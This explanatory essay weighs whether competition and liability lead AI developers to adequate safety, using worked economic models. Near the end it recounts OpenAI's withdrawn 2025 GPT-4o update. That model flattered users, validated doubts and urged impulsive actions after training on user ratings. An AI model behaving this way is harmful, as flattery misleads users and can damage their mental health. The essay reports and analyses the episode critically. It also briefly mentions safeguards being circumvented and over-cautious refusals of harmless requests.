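# Will markets find the right level of safety for AI systems?

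## The claim that markets will find the right level of safety

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide, within the limits of the law, how much testing and protection a system gets before release. The market claim is that competition leads them to choose about the level of safety society would choose. A company that sells a dangerous system loses customers to safer rivals, faces lawsuits from the people it has hurt, and damages the reputation it needs to sell its next product. Spending too much on precaution also hurts a company, because its product comes out late or costs more than buyers will pay. If both pressures are strong enough, developers settle near the right level without anyone having to set it for them. The question is most pressing for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and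 Google.

The argument depends partly on the difference between safety and reliability, which are easy to confuse. Reliability is how often a system does what its user wants, and safety is how rarely it harms anyone, including users and third parties. A model that writes working malware for anyone who asks is reliable but unsafe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, call a system safe if it reliably works as intended, and treat resistance to misuse as a separate matter of security. This narrower definition hides a problem for the market claim, because buyers have an obvious reason to pay for reliability but a weaker one to pay for the safety of strangers.

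External harm is harm to people other than the buyer and the seller that the seller does not pay for. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as the people in the cars. Liability is the part of the harm that the law makes the developer pay for. If a court awards an injured pedestrian full damages, the company pays for the harm, and it is no longer external.

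### The economic optimum

Perfect safety would cost more than it is worth. A developer can always run another round of tests, but each round tends to catch less than the one before. Economists therefore put the right level at the point where the last dollar spent on precaution prevents one dollar of expected harm (the sum of each possible harm's size times its probability). The table shows this calculation for an imaginary system, in millions of dollars, with the lowest total in each column in bold.

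| Months of testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Total for society | Total for a developer that pays for half the harm | Total for a developer that pays for a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50 | **20** |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 40 | 22 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 55 | **37.5** | 27 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | **50** | 40 | 34 |
| 4 | 40 | 12 | 52 | 46 | 42.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 8 | 58 | 54 | 51.6 |

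Three months costs society the least. The third month costs $10 million and prevents $15 million of expected harm, while a fourth would cost the same and prevent only $8 million. Expected harm of $20 million remains, because removing it would cost more than it would save.

The developer does the same calculation but counts only the share of the harm that it pays for. If *C(x)* is the cost of an amount of precaution *x*, and *H(x)* is the expected harm that remains, society wants the *x* that minimises *C(x) + H(x)*. A developer that pays for a share *s* of the harm, counting lost sales, damages and reputation together, minimises *C(x) + sH(x)*. If *s* is one half, it stops testing after two months. If *s* is one fifth, it does no testing, because the first month costs $10 million and would prevent $40 million of harm, but would save the developer only $8 million.

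A developer that bears anywhere from two thirds to all of the harm will test for three months, which is the best choice for society. If its share is one half, the total cost to society rises only from 50 to 55, but at one fifth it reaches 100. The share can also exceed one, since a scandal may cost a company more than the harm behind it. Above 1.25, this developer would test for four months, longer than is best for society. The range of shares that lead to three months is wide partly because the example counts testing in whole months. A developer that could adjust its testing by the day would test too little as soon as its share dropped below one.

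Askell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a company's whole budget, arguing that the company stops investing in responsible development once another dollar would earn more elsewhere in development. They also accept that when markets function well, and companies and consumers both know exactly what harm to expect from a product, companies should invest the socially optimal amount in its safety.

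### Who defends which part

No single author has set out the whole argument. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) come closest to doing so for accidents, in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and they think market forces will give companies an adequate incentive to prevent accidents "in many cases", with regulation to fill the gaps. They predict that firms will keep humans in control, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their main example is self-driving cars. When they wrote, Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, had pulled ahead, while Cruise was about to close and Uber had sold its self-driving unit. But by their own account Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so the example involves regulation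 as well as market forces.

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less favorable to the unaided market when they discuss competition. In a race to the bottom, each firm releases earlier, or with less care, than the firms would jointly prefer, because holding back alone would put it at a disadvantage. Narayanan and Kapoor call such races "historically extremely common" and give American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation as examples. They argue that the races happened because companies could push the costs of poor safety onto others, and because consumers and workers found safety hard to judge. The races ended when regulation made the companies bear those costs.

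Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, addresses whether engineers can make a dangerous technology safe by working on it, which is a separate question from whether markets will find the right level of safety. In a 2023 TIME interview, titled *Yann LeCun*, he compared AI with jet airliners. He argued that nobody in 1960 would have sent a thousand people across the Atlantic in an untested jet, and that airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning. TIME's editors noted that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Narayanan and Kapoor also list early aviation among their examples of races to the bottom. The comparison is a poor argument for leaving the safety of a young technology to competition, though it is a good argument for patience with one.

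The economist Tyler Cowen defends competition among AI companies out of concern about power, but he does not argue that it produces the right level of safety. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior*, Cowen (2026) wants the leading companies, including Meta and Google, to "roughly tie for first place" in a market that stays highly competitive. He says the heads of these companies distrust one another with very capable AI, and he would rather none of them won outright. His account of their motives counts against the claim that competition will make AI safe enough, since he thinks they worry sincerely about safety but worry more about losing the race.

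Developers speak of a "race to the top", in which a company that raises its safety standards pushes its rivals to match them. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists this race among the company's values and adds that "the market agrees". In the Fortune profile *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, Kahn (2025) credits the company's focus on safety with helping it win large business customers.

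In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2025 *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive said his company was the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and that other companies followed within months. This is evidence that developers copy one another, though Amodei did not claim that customers made them do it. He also said Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thinks the delay had real commercial consequences, which makes it an example of caution that lost money. Amodei does not rely on the market alone. In a 2026 essay, he wrote that Anthropic had supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois.

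*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives formal support to the idea that competition can raise safety. It models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build on it, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Accidents cost a firm money, so safety training lowers its costs and helps it take sales from its rivals. Each firm therefore tends to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider, however, may spend too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and does not capture the full value of its safety work. This counts against the market claim, since frontier developers are in the provider's position. Tsoy also assumes that accidents damage firms' reputations or lead to penalties, and models only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks.

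### The case against

Askell worries that competition tempts AI developers to cut corners, but in the abstract of a talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, she asks why companies in other private markets do not do so more often. In the 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues answer with the example of pharmaceuticals, where companies do not race to the bottom even though getting to market early is valuable. They think the most likely reason is that companies in established industries bear more of the cost of a safety failure, through external regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces. Together these raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers accept. If this is right, the safety of medicines is no evidence of what market forces would achieve on their own.

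They then argue that the supports are weaker for AI. Buyers cannot inspect a complex model, just as they cannot inspect aviation software, and even its developers find its failures hard to predict. Much of the harm falls on people who neither build nor buy the system, such as defendants assessed before trial by a biased program. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can move to another country. If progress came in a sudden leap, a company might gain such a large advantage that customers and courts would react too late to matter.

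Competition makes this worse when being first brings the largest reward. When one company cuts safety spending to move faster and overtakes its rivals, they cut theirs to catch up. The companies end up in much the same order, but every system is riskier. Askell and colleagues consider this outcome strictly worse for the companies than if none had made the cuts. A price war also leaves firms collectively worse off than they could be, but it benefits customers, while a race to cut safety spending harms the public as well as the firms.

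The argument depends on a first-mover advantage, the extra market share or profit a firm keeps because it released before its rivals. The paper acknowledges that AI may offer little such advantage and that latecomers often do better in other industries. Its three authors describe it as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios. To study a kind of worst case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they do not believe this.

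The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence for policymakers, similarly describes market failures. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the product's price does not reflect the harm to the victim. A firm that delays a release for further tests also risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Existing liability law may not correct this, because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. The passage shows that market incentives can work against safety, but it does not estimate how far actual safety falls short.

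Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with these critics less than you would expect from their labels. Both camps think that industries become safe when companies bear the cost of their own failures. They disagree about how much of that cost AI developers already bear and how seriously to take harms that no company could repay.

### The five premises

The reasoning behind the market claim comes down to five premises.

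1. **Buyers pay for safety.** They accept a higher price or a less capable system in return for less harm, which is false if they pay only for reliability or for their own protection.
2. **Buyers can observe it.** They can tell a safer system from a more dangerous one before they choose, which is false if neither a trial nor long use reveals the difference.
3. **The cost of harm returns to the developer.** It comes back as lost sales, damages or lost reputation, and the premise fails where victims cannot trace the harm, have no claim in law, or are owed more than the company owns.
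4. **Competition does not reward haste.** A developer that waits to finish its tests loses little to its rivals, unless an early release wins customers, data or capital that later entrants cannot win back.
5. **Mistakes can be corrected after release.** The developer learns of a fault and repairs it while the damage is still small, which is false if the harm is irreversible or spreads faster than the repair.

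The premises can partly substitute for one another. If the law made developers pay for all the harm they caused, they would have the right incentive even if buyers could not judge safety. If every victim were a well-informed customer, the law would add little. The market claim is weakest where buyers cannot see the danger and victims cannot recover damages.

Liability also makes it hard to separate the market from the state. Hadfield and Freedman stress in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that liability rules are an exercise of public authority, and that insurers cannot price AI risk until those rules are clear. Defenders of the market claim who count lawsuits among the pressures on developers are therefore relying on government. The version of the claim worth testing is that competition and general contract and injury law are enough, without safety rules written for AI.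 A Lawfare article agrees that the threat of judgments and settlements can make developers more careful, but it gives such law "an important, albeit subsidiary, role" and favors administrative regulation if only one can be chosen.

### Some safety, enough safety, and catastrophes

Evidence for the premises can support conclusions of very different strength. Few people dispute that markets supply *some* safety, and Askell and colleagues take this as their starting point. In the table, a developer that pays for only half the harm still reduces the harm from 100 to 35.

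The claim that markets supply *enough* safety is much stronger than the claim that they supply some, because it requires developers to bear nearly all of the harm their systems cause. A company's record of fixing faults and pleasing customers can't establish this, because it leaves out harm that cost the company nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor, the writers most sympathetic to the claim, accept it only for accidents, and then in many cases rather than all, with regulation available if markets fall short.

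The claim that markets supply enough safety against catastrophes is stronger still. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a very large company might "take down civilization with it" before its carelessness put it out of business, though they regard such concentration of power as the bigger problem. They treat catastrophe from AI that acts against its makers' intentions as speculative. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) thinks market forces are unlikely to deal with catastrophic risks, because the organisations that build AI do not bear the costs of diffuse harm to society. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, argues that a developer stands to gain trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the economy, while nobody would be left to hold the developer liable if that AI caused human extinction.

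A developer would also suffer in a catastrophe, which gives it some reason to take care, but it may give too little weight to everyone else's losses. The share of the harm it pays for also shrinks as the harm grows. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and notes that a firm's liability is limited to what it can pay. A company with $1 trillion that caused harm on that scale would pay for at most a sixteenth of it. The developer in the table won't pay for even one month of testing unless its share is more than a quarter.

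## How a profit-seeking developer decides when to release

A developer that has trained a system can release it at once, test it first or shelve it. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), the economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci work out which of these a company would choose if it cared only about profit, and which would be best for society. Most of the paper is about two rival firms, but it starts with one firm that has no competitors. That firm can't be in a race, so if it still releases too early, the cause is how much of the harm it pays for.

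The release threshold is the highest probability of being unsafe at which a system is still worth releasing. The private threshold is the developer's, and the social threshold is society's. If the private threshold is higher, the developer releases some systems that society would want it to hold back. If it is lower, the developer holds back some systems that society would be better off having.

### The quantities in the model

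Choi and colleagues express all amounts of money as multiples of the profit a safe system earns in one period, so this profit equals 1. *C*, which stood for the cost of precaution in the earlier example, here stands for the benefit to buyers. The last column gives the values for an imaginary system that would earn its developer $1 billion per period.

| Symbol | Meaning in the model | Counterpart in a real release decision | Example |
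|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Profit from a safe system in one period | Income from subscriptions and business customers, less running costs | $1 billion |
| *C* | What buyers gain from a safe system in one period, beyond the price they pay | The value of the hours a programmer saves, less the subscription | 1 |
| *L* | What the developer pays if the system is unsafe | Damages and settlements | 4 |
| *D* | Total harm if the system is unsafe, including the part the developer pays for | Losses to users, third parties and the public | 20 |
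| *λ* | Probability that the system is unsafe, before any test | The developer's own risk assessment | varies |
| *β* | Probability that a test detects an unsafe system | The quality of safety evaluations and of red-teaming, in which experts attack the system to find its weaknesses | 0.8 |
| *δ* | Weight of the second period relative to the first | How much the market after testing is worth, compared with the sales lost during it | 1 |

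In this model, a system is either safe or unsafe. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe in its first period on sale, so release always reveals whether a system is safe. The developer can then withdraw an unsafe system, after which it does no further harm. Testing is free but delays release by one period. A test never flags a safe system, but it misses some unsafe ones, so a system that passes is more likely to be safe but may still be unsafe.

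Paying *L* only moves money from the developer to others, so it leaves the total harm unchanged. But lost customers and a damaged reputation would affect the developer's decision in the same way as *L*, and a defender of the market claim would want to count them. In this model, the premise that the cost of harm falls on the developer is a premise about the size of *L*.

### A market that lasts one period

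Suppose first that the developer has only one period in which to sell and no chance to test. The system is safe with probability 1 − *λ*, in which case the developer earns 1. It is unsafe with probability *λ*, in which case the developer pays *L*. Release is worthwhile if

(1 − *λ*) − *λL* > 0, which means *λ* < 1/(1 + *L*).

When *L* = 4, the threshold is 20%. At that risk, the developer has an 80% chance of earning $1 billion and a 20% chance of paying $4 billion, so its expected profit is zero.

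Society counts the buyers' gain as well as the profit, and all of the harm instead of the developer's part of it. It wants a release if

(1 − *λ*)(1 + *C*) − *λD* > 0, which means *λ* < (1 + *C*)/(1 + *C* + *D*).

In the example this is 2/22, or about 9%. The developer would accept more than twice as much risk as society would.

### Releasing at once or testing first

Now let the market last two periods. If the developer releases at once and the system is safe, it earns 1 in the first period and *δ* in the second. If the system is unsafe, the developer pays *L*, withdraws it and earns nothing more. The expected profit from releasing at once is

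(1 − *λ*)(1 + *δ*) − *λL*.

A developer that tests first sells nothing in the first period. A safe system passes and earns *δ* in the second. An unsafe system slips through with probability 1 − *β* and then costs the developer *δL*, while one that the test catches never goes on sale. The expected profit from testing first is

*δ*[(1 − *λ*) − *λ*(1 − *β*)*L*].

Subtracting this from the profit of releasing at once leaves (1 − *λ*) − [1 − *δ*(1 − *β*)]*λL*. The developer skips the test if that difference is positive, which happens when

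*λ* < 1/(1 + [1 − *δ*(1 − *β*)]*L*).

In the example, the threshold is 1/4.2, or about 24%, compared with 20% for a single period. It is higher because an early release also serves as an experiment, from which the developer learns for certain whether the system is safe. A developer that relied on the test might still sell an unsafe system in the second period.

Above 24% the developer tests. It releases after a clean result as long as the expected profit from testing first is positive, which requires

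*λ* < 1/(1 + (1 − *β*)*L*).

This gives 1/1.8, or about 56%. Above that level even a clean test wouldn't reassure the developer enough, so it shelves the system.

The 56% threshold refers to the risk before the test. Suppose 500 of 900 systems are unsafe. The test catches 400 of those, and the other 100 pass along with all 400 safe systems. The risk after a clean test is therefore 100 in 500, or 20%, the same as the threshold for a single period. In general, a clean test reduces the risk from *λ* to *λ*(1 − *β*)/(1 − *βλ*).

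Choi and colleagues show that testing is worthwhile only if *β* exceeds *δ*/(1 + *δ*), which in the example means the test must catch more than half of all unsafe systems. With a worse test, both the developer and society would choose between releasing at once and never releasing. The threshold rises with *δ*, so if the second period counted four times as much as the first, a test would have to catch more than 80%. This is odd, because a short test before a long period of sales seems like the best case for testing. It happens because *δ* multiplies the harm in the second period as well as the profit, so a disaster after testing counts as far more harmful than one before. That fits harms that build up with use, but not a single catastrophe that does the same damage whenever it happens. The example avoids this problem by weighting the periods equally.

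### What society would choose

The social thresholds follow from the same steps, with 1 + *C* in place of the profit and *D* in place of *L*. Releasing at once is worth (1 − *λ*)(1 + *δ*)(1 + *C*) − *λD* to society, and testing first is worth *δ*[(1 − *λ*)(1 + *C*) − *λ*(1 − *β*)*D*]. Society therefore prefers an immediate release if

*λ* < (1 + *C*)/(1 + *C* + [1 − *δ*(1 − *β*)]*D*),

and a release after a clean test if

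*λ* < (1 + *C*)/(1 + *C* + (1 − *β*)*D*).

These come to 2/18 (about 11%) and 2/6 (about 33%). The developer and society agree about very safe and very dangerous systems, but disagree about two ranges in between.

| Risk before testing | What the developer does | What society would choose |
|---|---|---|
| Below 11% | Releases at once | Release at once |
| 11% to 24% | Releases at once | Test first |
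| 24% to 33% | Tests first | Test first |
| 33% to 56% | Tests first | Shelve |
| Above 56% | Shelves | Shelve |

Suppose a system has a 20% risk. The developer's expected gain is $800 million if it releases the system immediately and $640 million if it tests first, so it skips the test. For society as a whole, including the developer, testing first brings an expected gain of $800 million, while immediate release brings an expected loss of $800 million. On average, skipping the test earns the developer an extra $160 million and costs society $1.6 billion, ten times as much.

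When the risk is 40%, the developer tests the system, and a clean result lowers the risk to about 12%. Releasing the system then earns the developer roughly $410 million on average, at an expected cost to society of about $590 million. The developer would look responsible from the outside, because it delayed the product, ran a fairly accurate test and released only after a clean result.

Better tests help, but the developer would still test less often than society would want. If the test caught every unsafe system, the developer would never release a dangerous system after testing it. But it would still skip the test whenever the risk was below 20%, while society would want one at any risk above 9%.

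### The liability that makes the two agree

Every private threshold above has the form 1/(1 + *aL*). The multiplier *a* is 1 in the one-period market, 1 − *δ*(1 − *β*) for skipping the test and 1 − *β* for releasing after a clean one. Dividing the top and bottom of each social threshold by 1 + *C* turns it into 1/(1 + *aD*/(1 + *C*)). The private and social thresholds are therefore equal when

*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*).

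In the example, this is 20/2, so the developer should pay $10 billion of the $20 billion of harm. Its thresholds then fall to 11% and 33%, the same as society's.

A developer should pay for only half of the harm it causes because it receives only half of the benefit. A safe system is worth $2 billion per period, of which the developer keeps $1 billion and buyers keep the rest. If the developer pays the same fraction of the harm as it keeps of the benefit, its expected profit is always half of society's expected gain, so the decision that maximizes its expected profit also maximizes society's expected gain.

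Choi and colleagues also express this by comparing two ratios. The first is the harm other people bear for each dollar of harm the developer pays for, and the second is the amount buyers gain for each dollar the developer earns. If the first ratio is larger, the developer is too hasty. With *L* = 4, others bear four dollars of harm for each dollar the developer pays, while buyers gain one dollar for each dollar it earns.

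If the harm ratio is smaller than the benefit ratio, the developer is too cautious. If a court made this developer pay the full $20 billion, the developer would skip the test only below a risk of 6% and would shelve any system with a risk above 20%. At a risk of 25%, testing the system and releasing it after a clean result would be worth $500 million to society on average, but the developer would expect to lose $250 million and would shelve the system. It would still be too cautious if it had to pay $15 billion, a quarter less than the full harm. Excessive caution also harms people by depriving them of useful products, though they rarely know what they have missed.

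The right liability depends heavily on *C*, which is hard to measure. If buyers gained four times the developer's profit instead of an equal amount, *D*/(1 + *C*) would be 4, and the developer in the example would be making exactly the right decisions while paying for a fifth of the harm. Anyone who calls a developer reckless because it escapes most of the cost of its failures, or who calls it safe enough, is therefore assuming something about how much others benefit. Nothing in the model moves *L* towards the right value, which is a problem for the claim that markets will find the right level of safety. Courts normally base damages on what victims lost, which has no fixed relation to what satisfied customers gained.

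A second model, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), implies that the developer should pay for all of the harm to others. The results differ because the single developer in this model charges each household the most it would be willing to pay, which leaves buyers with no gain beyond the price. That amounts to setting *C* to zero, in which case the formula of Choi and colleagues also gives *L* = *D*. Without regulation, this developer can never be too cautious, because it captures all of the benefit and bears at most a small part of the external harm. The case for limiting liability is therefore strongest for products priced far below their value to buyers.

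Legal scholars make a similar argument. In US law, a defendant is liable for negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it must pay however careful it was. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers of general-purpose models, partly because negligence takes more account than strict liability of a risky activity's benefits to other people. A court that weighed those benefits would informally do what the formula does with *C*.

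In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua study products such as self-driving vehicles and find that charging a company more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can make society better off. They assume that AI may also cause harm so large that full liability is impractical. Higher payments for ordinary accidents then discourage companies from giving the product too much autonomy. This is compatible with the result of Choi and colleagues, who use a single figure for all harm and don't ask how to divide it between small and large accidents.

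Gans (2026) finds in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* that partial liability can be best for a reason unrelated to buyers' gains. He models a bank and an attacker who both search the bank's software for weaknesses. The bank gets early access to an AI model. Higher liability makes the bank repair more, but the attacker hurries if it expects those repairs, so the extra spending on defence can exceed the harm it prevents.

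### What the model leaves out

Choi and colleagues take the risk *λ* as given and note that they leave out a developer's spending on safety, so their liability formula covers only when to release. In the earlier example of months of testing, a developer that paid for half the harm stopped testing too soon, because it bore the whole cost of the testing. In the release model, paying for half the harm leads to the right decision, because buyers bear part of the cost of a delay. A liability rule that gets the timing right could therefore leave a developer spending too little on safety, and one that gets the spending right could make it too slow to release.

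The model also has only one size of harm, *D*. Treating *D* as an average would hide a difference that matters to the developer. If unsafe, one system might always cause $20 billion of harm, while another might have a one in ten chance of causing $200 billion and otherwise cause none. The average harm is the same, so society would apply the same 9% threshold to both in a one-period market. A developer that owed full damages but owned only $30 billion would expect to pay $20 billion if the first system were unsafe and $3 billion if the second were. It would release the first only if the risk of its being unsafe were below 5%, but would release the second at any risk up to 25%. A first period without harm would also be only weak evidence that the second system is safe, whereas in the model it is proof of safety.

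Real tests sometimes raise false alarms. If the test in the example wrongly rejected one safe system in ten, and the developer obeyed every alarm, testing would be less attractive. The developer would skip the test when the risk was below about 26%, instead of 24%, and would release after a clean result only when the risk was below 53%, instead of 56%. Society's thresholds would move in the same directions, from 11% to 12% and from 33% to 31%. These changes are small, but a test that rejected half of all safe systems would move the thresholds much more.

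The US government may have raised a false alarm about a model after its release. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes how a US export control directive of June 12, 2026 effectively suspended worldwide access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company found a way around the model's safeguards. According to Third Way, no systematic evaluation had found Fable more dangerous than other models. But the weakness was real, so the case shows only that a government can stop a product before anyone has established how dangerous it is.

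In the model, the accuracy of the test doesn't depend on liability. But Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which would lower *β*. Suppose that raising *L* from 4 to 10 led the developer to switch to a test that caught only half of all unsafe systems. It would then release systems with a risk of up to about 17% without testing them, and would release nothing riskier. The untested systems would include those with a 15% risk, which it would have tested with the better method. Some of the benefit of higher liability would therefore be lost.

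The formula also assumes that managers know *λ*. If the true risk is 20% but they believe it is 10%, a developer with the ideal liability of $10 billion will release at once, although it would have tested had it known the true risk. Liability determines how high the risk must be before a developer tests, but it can't correct managers' estimate of that risk. Guerreiro and colleagues find that even full liability fails when developers are more optimistic about the risk than society is. Managers who overestimate the risk hold back systems that they should release.

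A real developer can also release a system to some people before others. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer learns about the risk by giving the system to a limited number of users, and adding users makes the developer more likely to learn something but also increases the harm. Their example is Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Oracle's Gambit* that for models useful to both attackers and defenders of software, the important choice is who gets access first, and that a threshold for releasing or withholding the model does not determine this.

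Choi and colleagues treat a system that is not yet on sale as idle and harmless. In practice, a developer can use it internally, a stage that Ramakrishnan discusses separately from release. Choi and colleagues mention that a company with better internal models can build the next version faster. The developer therefore loses less by waiting and should be more patient than the model predicts, but buyers still go without the product. Internal use also means that waiting carries some risk. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a Substack essay, tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos soon after training it, because delays could lead to an extreme concentration of power. The essay allows that delays may reduce misuse over weeks or months. If its concern about concentration of power is justified, the social threshold for immediate release is higher than the model implies.

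Finally, buyers in Choi and colleagues' model never react to danger. A system that turns out to be safe earns the same profit whether customers thought the risk was 1% or 50%. Guerreiro and colleagues instead assume that households pay less for a system they expect to harm them, so the developer loses income before any harm occurs. This gives it another reason for caution, and a developer whose customers could judge their own risk would be less hasty than the one in the example. But the price does not fall if the system endangers only people who don't buy it.

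## Whether buyers pay for the safety that matters

Buyers don't need an AI system to be perfect. A business that uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks such as paying invoices on its own, needs the agent to save more than its failures cost. Suppose that each task saves the business *v*, after it has paid for the agent, and that each failure costs it *c*. If the agent fails at a rate *p*, the average gain per task is *v* − *pc*, so the agent is worth using if

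*p* < *v*/*c*.

This limit is the buyer's break-even error rate. If a task saves $20 and a failure costs $400, the rate is 5%. Over 100 tasks, the business would save $2,000 and lose the same amount to five failures.

Now suppose that each failure also costs outsiders $1,600, and nobody compensates them. The total cost of a failure is $2,000, and the socially acceptable failure rate is 1%. An agent that fails 3% of the time earns the business $8 per task and costs outsiders $48. The business would pay up to $4 per task to reduce the failure rate by one percentage point, but that reduction would be worth $20 to society.

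The break-even rate varies widely between tasks, as these imaginary examples show.

| Task | Saving per task | Cost of a failure to the buyer | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting an internal email | $2 | $4 | 50% |
| Drafting code for a programmer to review | $50 | $250 | 20% |
| Refunding a customer | $5 | $100 | 5% |
| Paying a supplier | $10 | $10,000 | 0.1% |

Evaluators often report the length of task that an agent can complete 50% or 80% of the time. A 50% success rate is just enough for the emails and 80% is just enough for the code, but both are far below what the refunds and payments require. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lists a "capability-reliability gap" among the reasons why tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. He gives the example of an AI system that passes the bar exam, although a lawyer's job isn't to answer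 exam questions.

A buyer can also check the agent's work. Suppose that a check costs $5 and catches nine in ten failures before they do damage. When a check catches a failure, the business has to do the task itself and loses the $20 saving. With the figures from the first example, the business would pay for checks only if the agent failed more than about 1.5% of the time, but checks would benefit society as a whole at any failure rate above about 0.3%. At a failure rate of 1%, skipping the check saves the business about $1.60 per task and costs society as a whole about $12.80.

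This qualifies Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that market forces will lead companies to keep AI under human control. Companies have good reason to control errors that are expensive for them. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if staff had to approve every action an AI took, the company would usually lose out to a less safe competitor, or the approval would become a formality. They have more confidence in audits, monitoring and limits on what an agent can access, which preserve more of the benefit of automation.

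### When reliability and safety part

An agent that deletes a customer's files is both unreliable and unsafe. The customer bears the loss, usually notices it and can switch to another product, so buyers have a strong reason to pay for this kind of safety. According to Kahn's profile, Anthropic's reputation for safety has won it large business customers. They may be buying protection against losses of their own, so their choice is weaker evidence that they would pay to protect strangers.

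A customer who wants help with a crime will pay more for a system without safeguards. Honest customers may also prefer one. Suppose that one customer in 10,000 would use a model to do $5 million of harm, an average of $500 per customer. A safeguard prevents this but sometimes refuses harmless requests, which costs the average honest customer $10 a year. The safeguard is worth having, yet the average honest customer would be $10 a year better off with a rival product that lacks it. Even customers who worry about becoming victims have little reason to buy the safer model, because criminals could still buy the other one.

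Rare failures weaken demand for safety even when the buyer is the victim, because a company can't lose more than it owns. If using an AI system saves $20 per task and a failure would do $40 million of damage, the break-even failure rate is one in 2 million tasks. A company worth $1 million would accept a rate as high as one in 50,000, because its creditors and the other victims would bear any losses beyond $1 million. The company would also struggle to measure either rate.

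A product can also please its users while harming them. Their satisfaction then encourages the developer to make the product worse, as happened at OpenAI in 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company acknowledged that this behavior could affect users' mental health and make them emotionally over-reliant on the chatbot.

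A change in training was part of the cause. OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and making high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main score that limited sycophancy.

OpenAI then gave candidate versions to small groups of users and compared the results. The New York Times reported that users preferred the responses of one version, which employees called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Its investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

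The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users excessively, and employees set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI confirms that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had no test for it in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers had to choose between the testers' impressions and favorable numbers. They released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

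OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained about the flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let behavior problems block a release even when user tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and to add an opt-in trial phase for users. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version OpenAI restored was a March update that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding.

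A defender of the market claim can point out that users rejected the product and the company withdrew it in less than a week. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which suggests that the company had misread its customers. If so, better measures of what customers want over time would have prevented the mistake. But users were complaining about flattery so crude that they found it ridiculous. A model that flattered them more subtly might have kept the higher ratings and the daily visits.

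Experiments suggest that people do like subtler flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, one using live conversations with an AI and the other using hypothetical ones. Participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses. The paper warns that such preferences may reward developers for sycophancy despite its risks.

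Frequent use is not a good measure of benefit either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but either way a company would be wrong to count their visits as satisfaction. The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some of the cases have led to lawsuits, but together they don't establish how often the chatbot was the cause.

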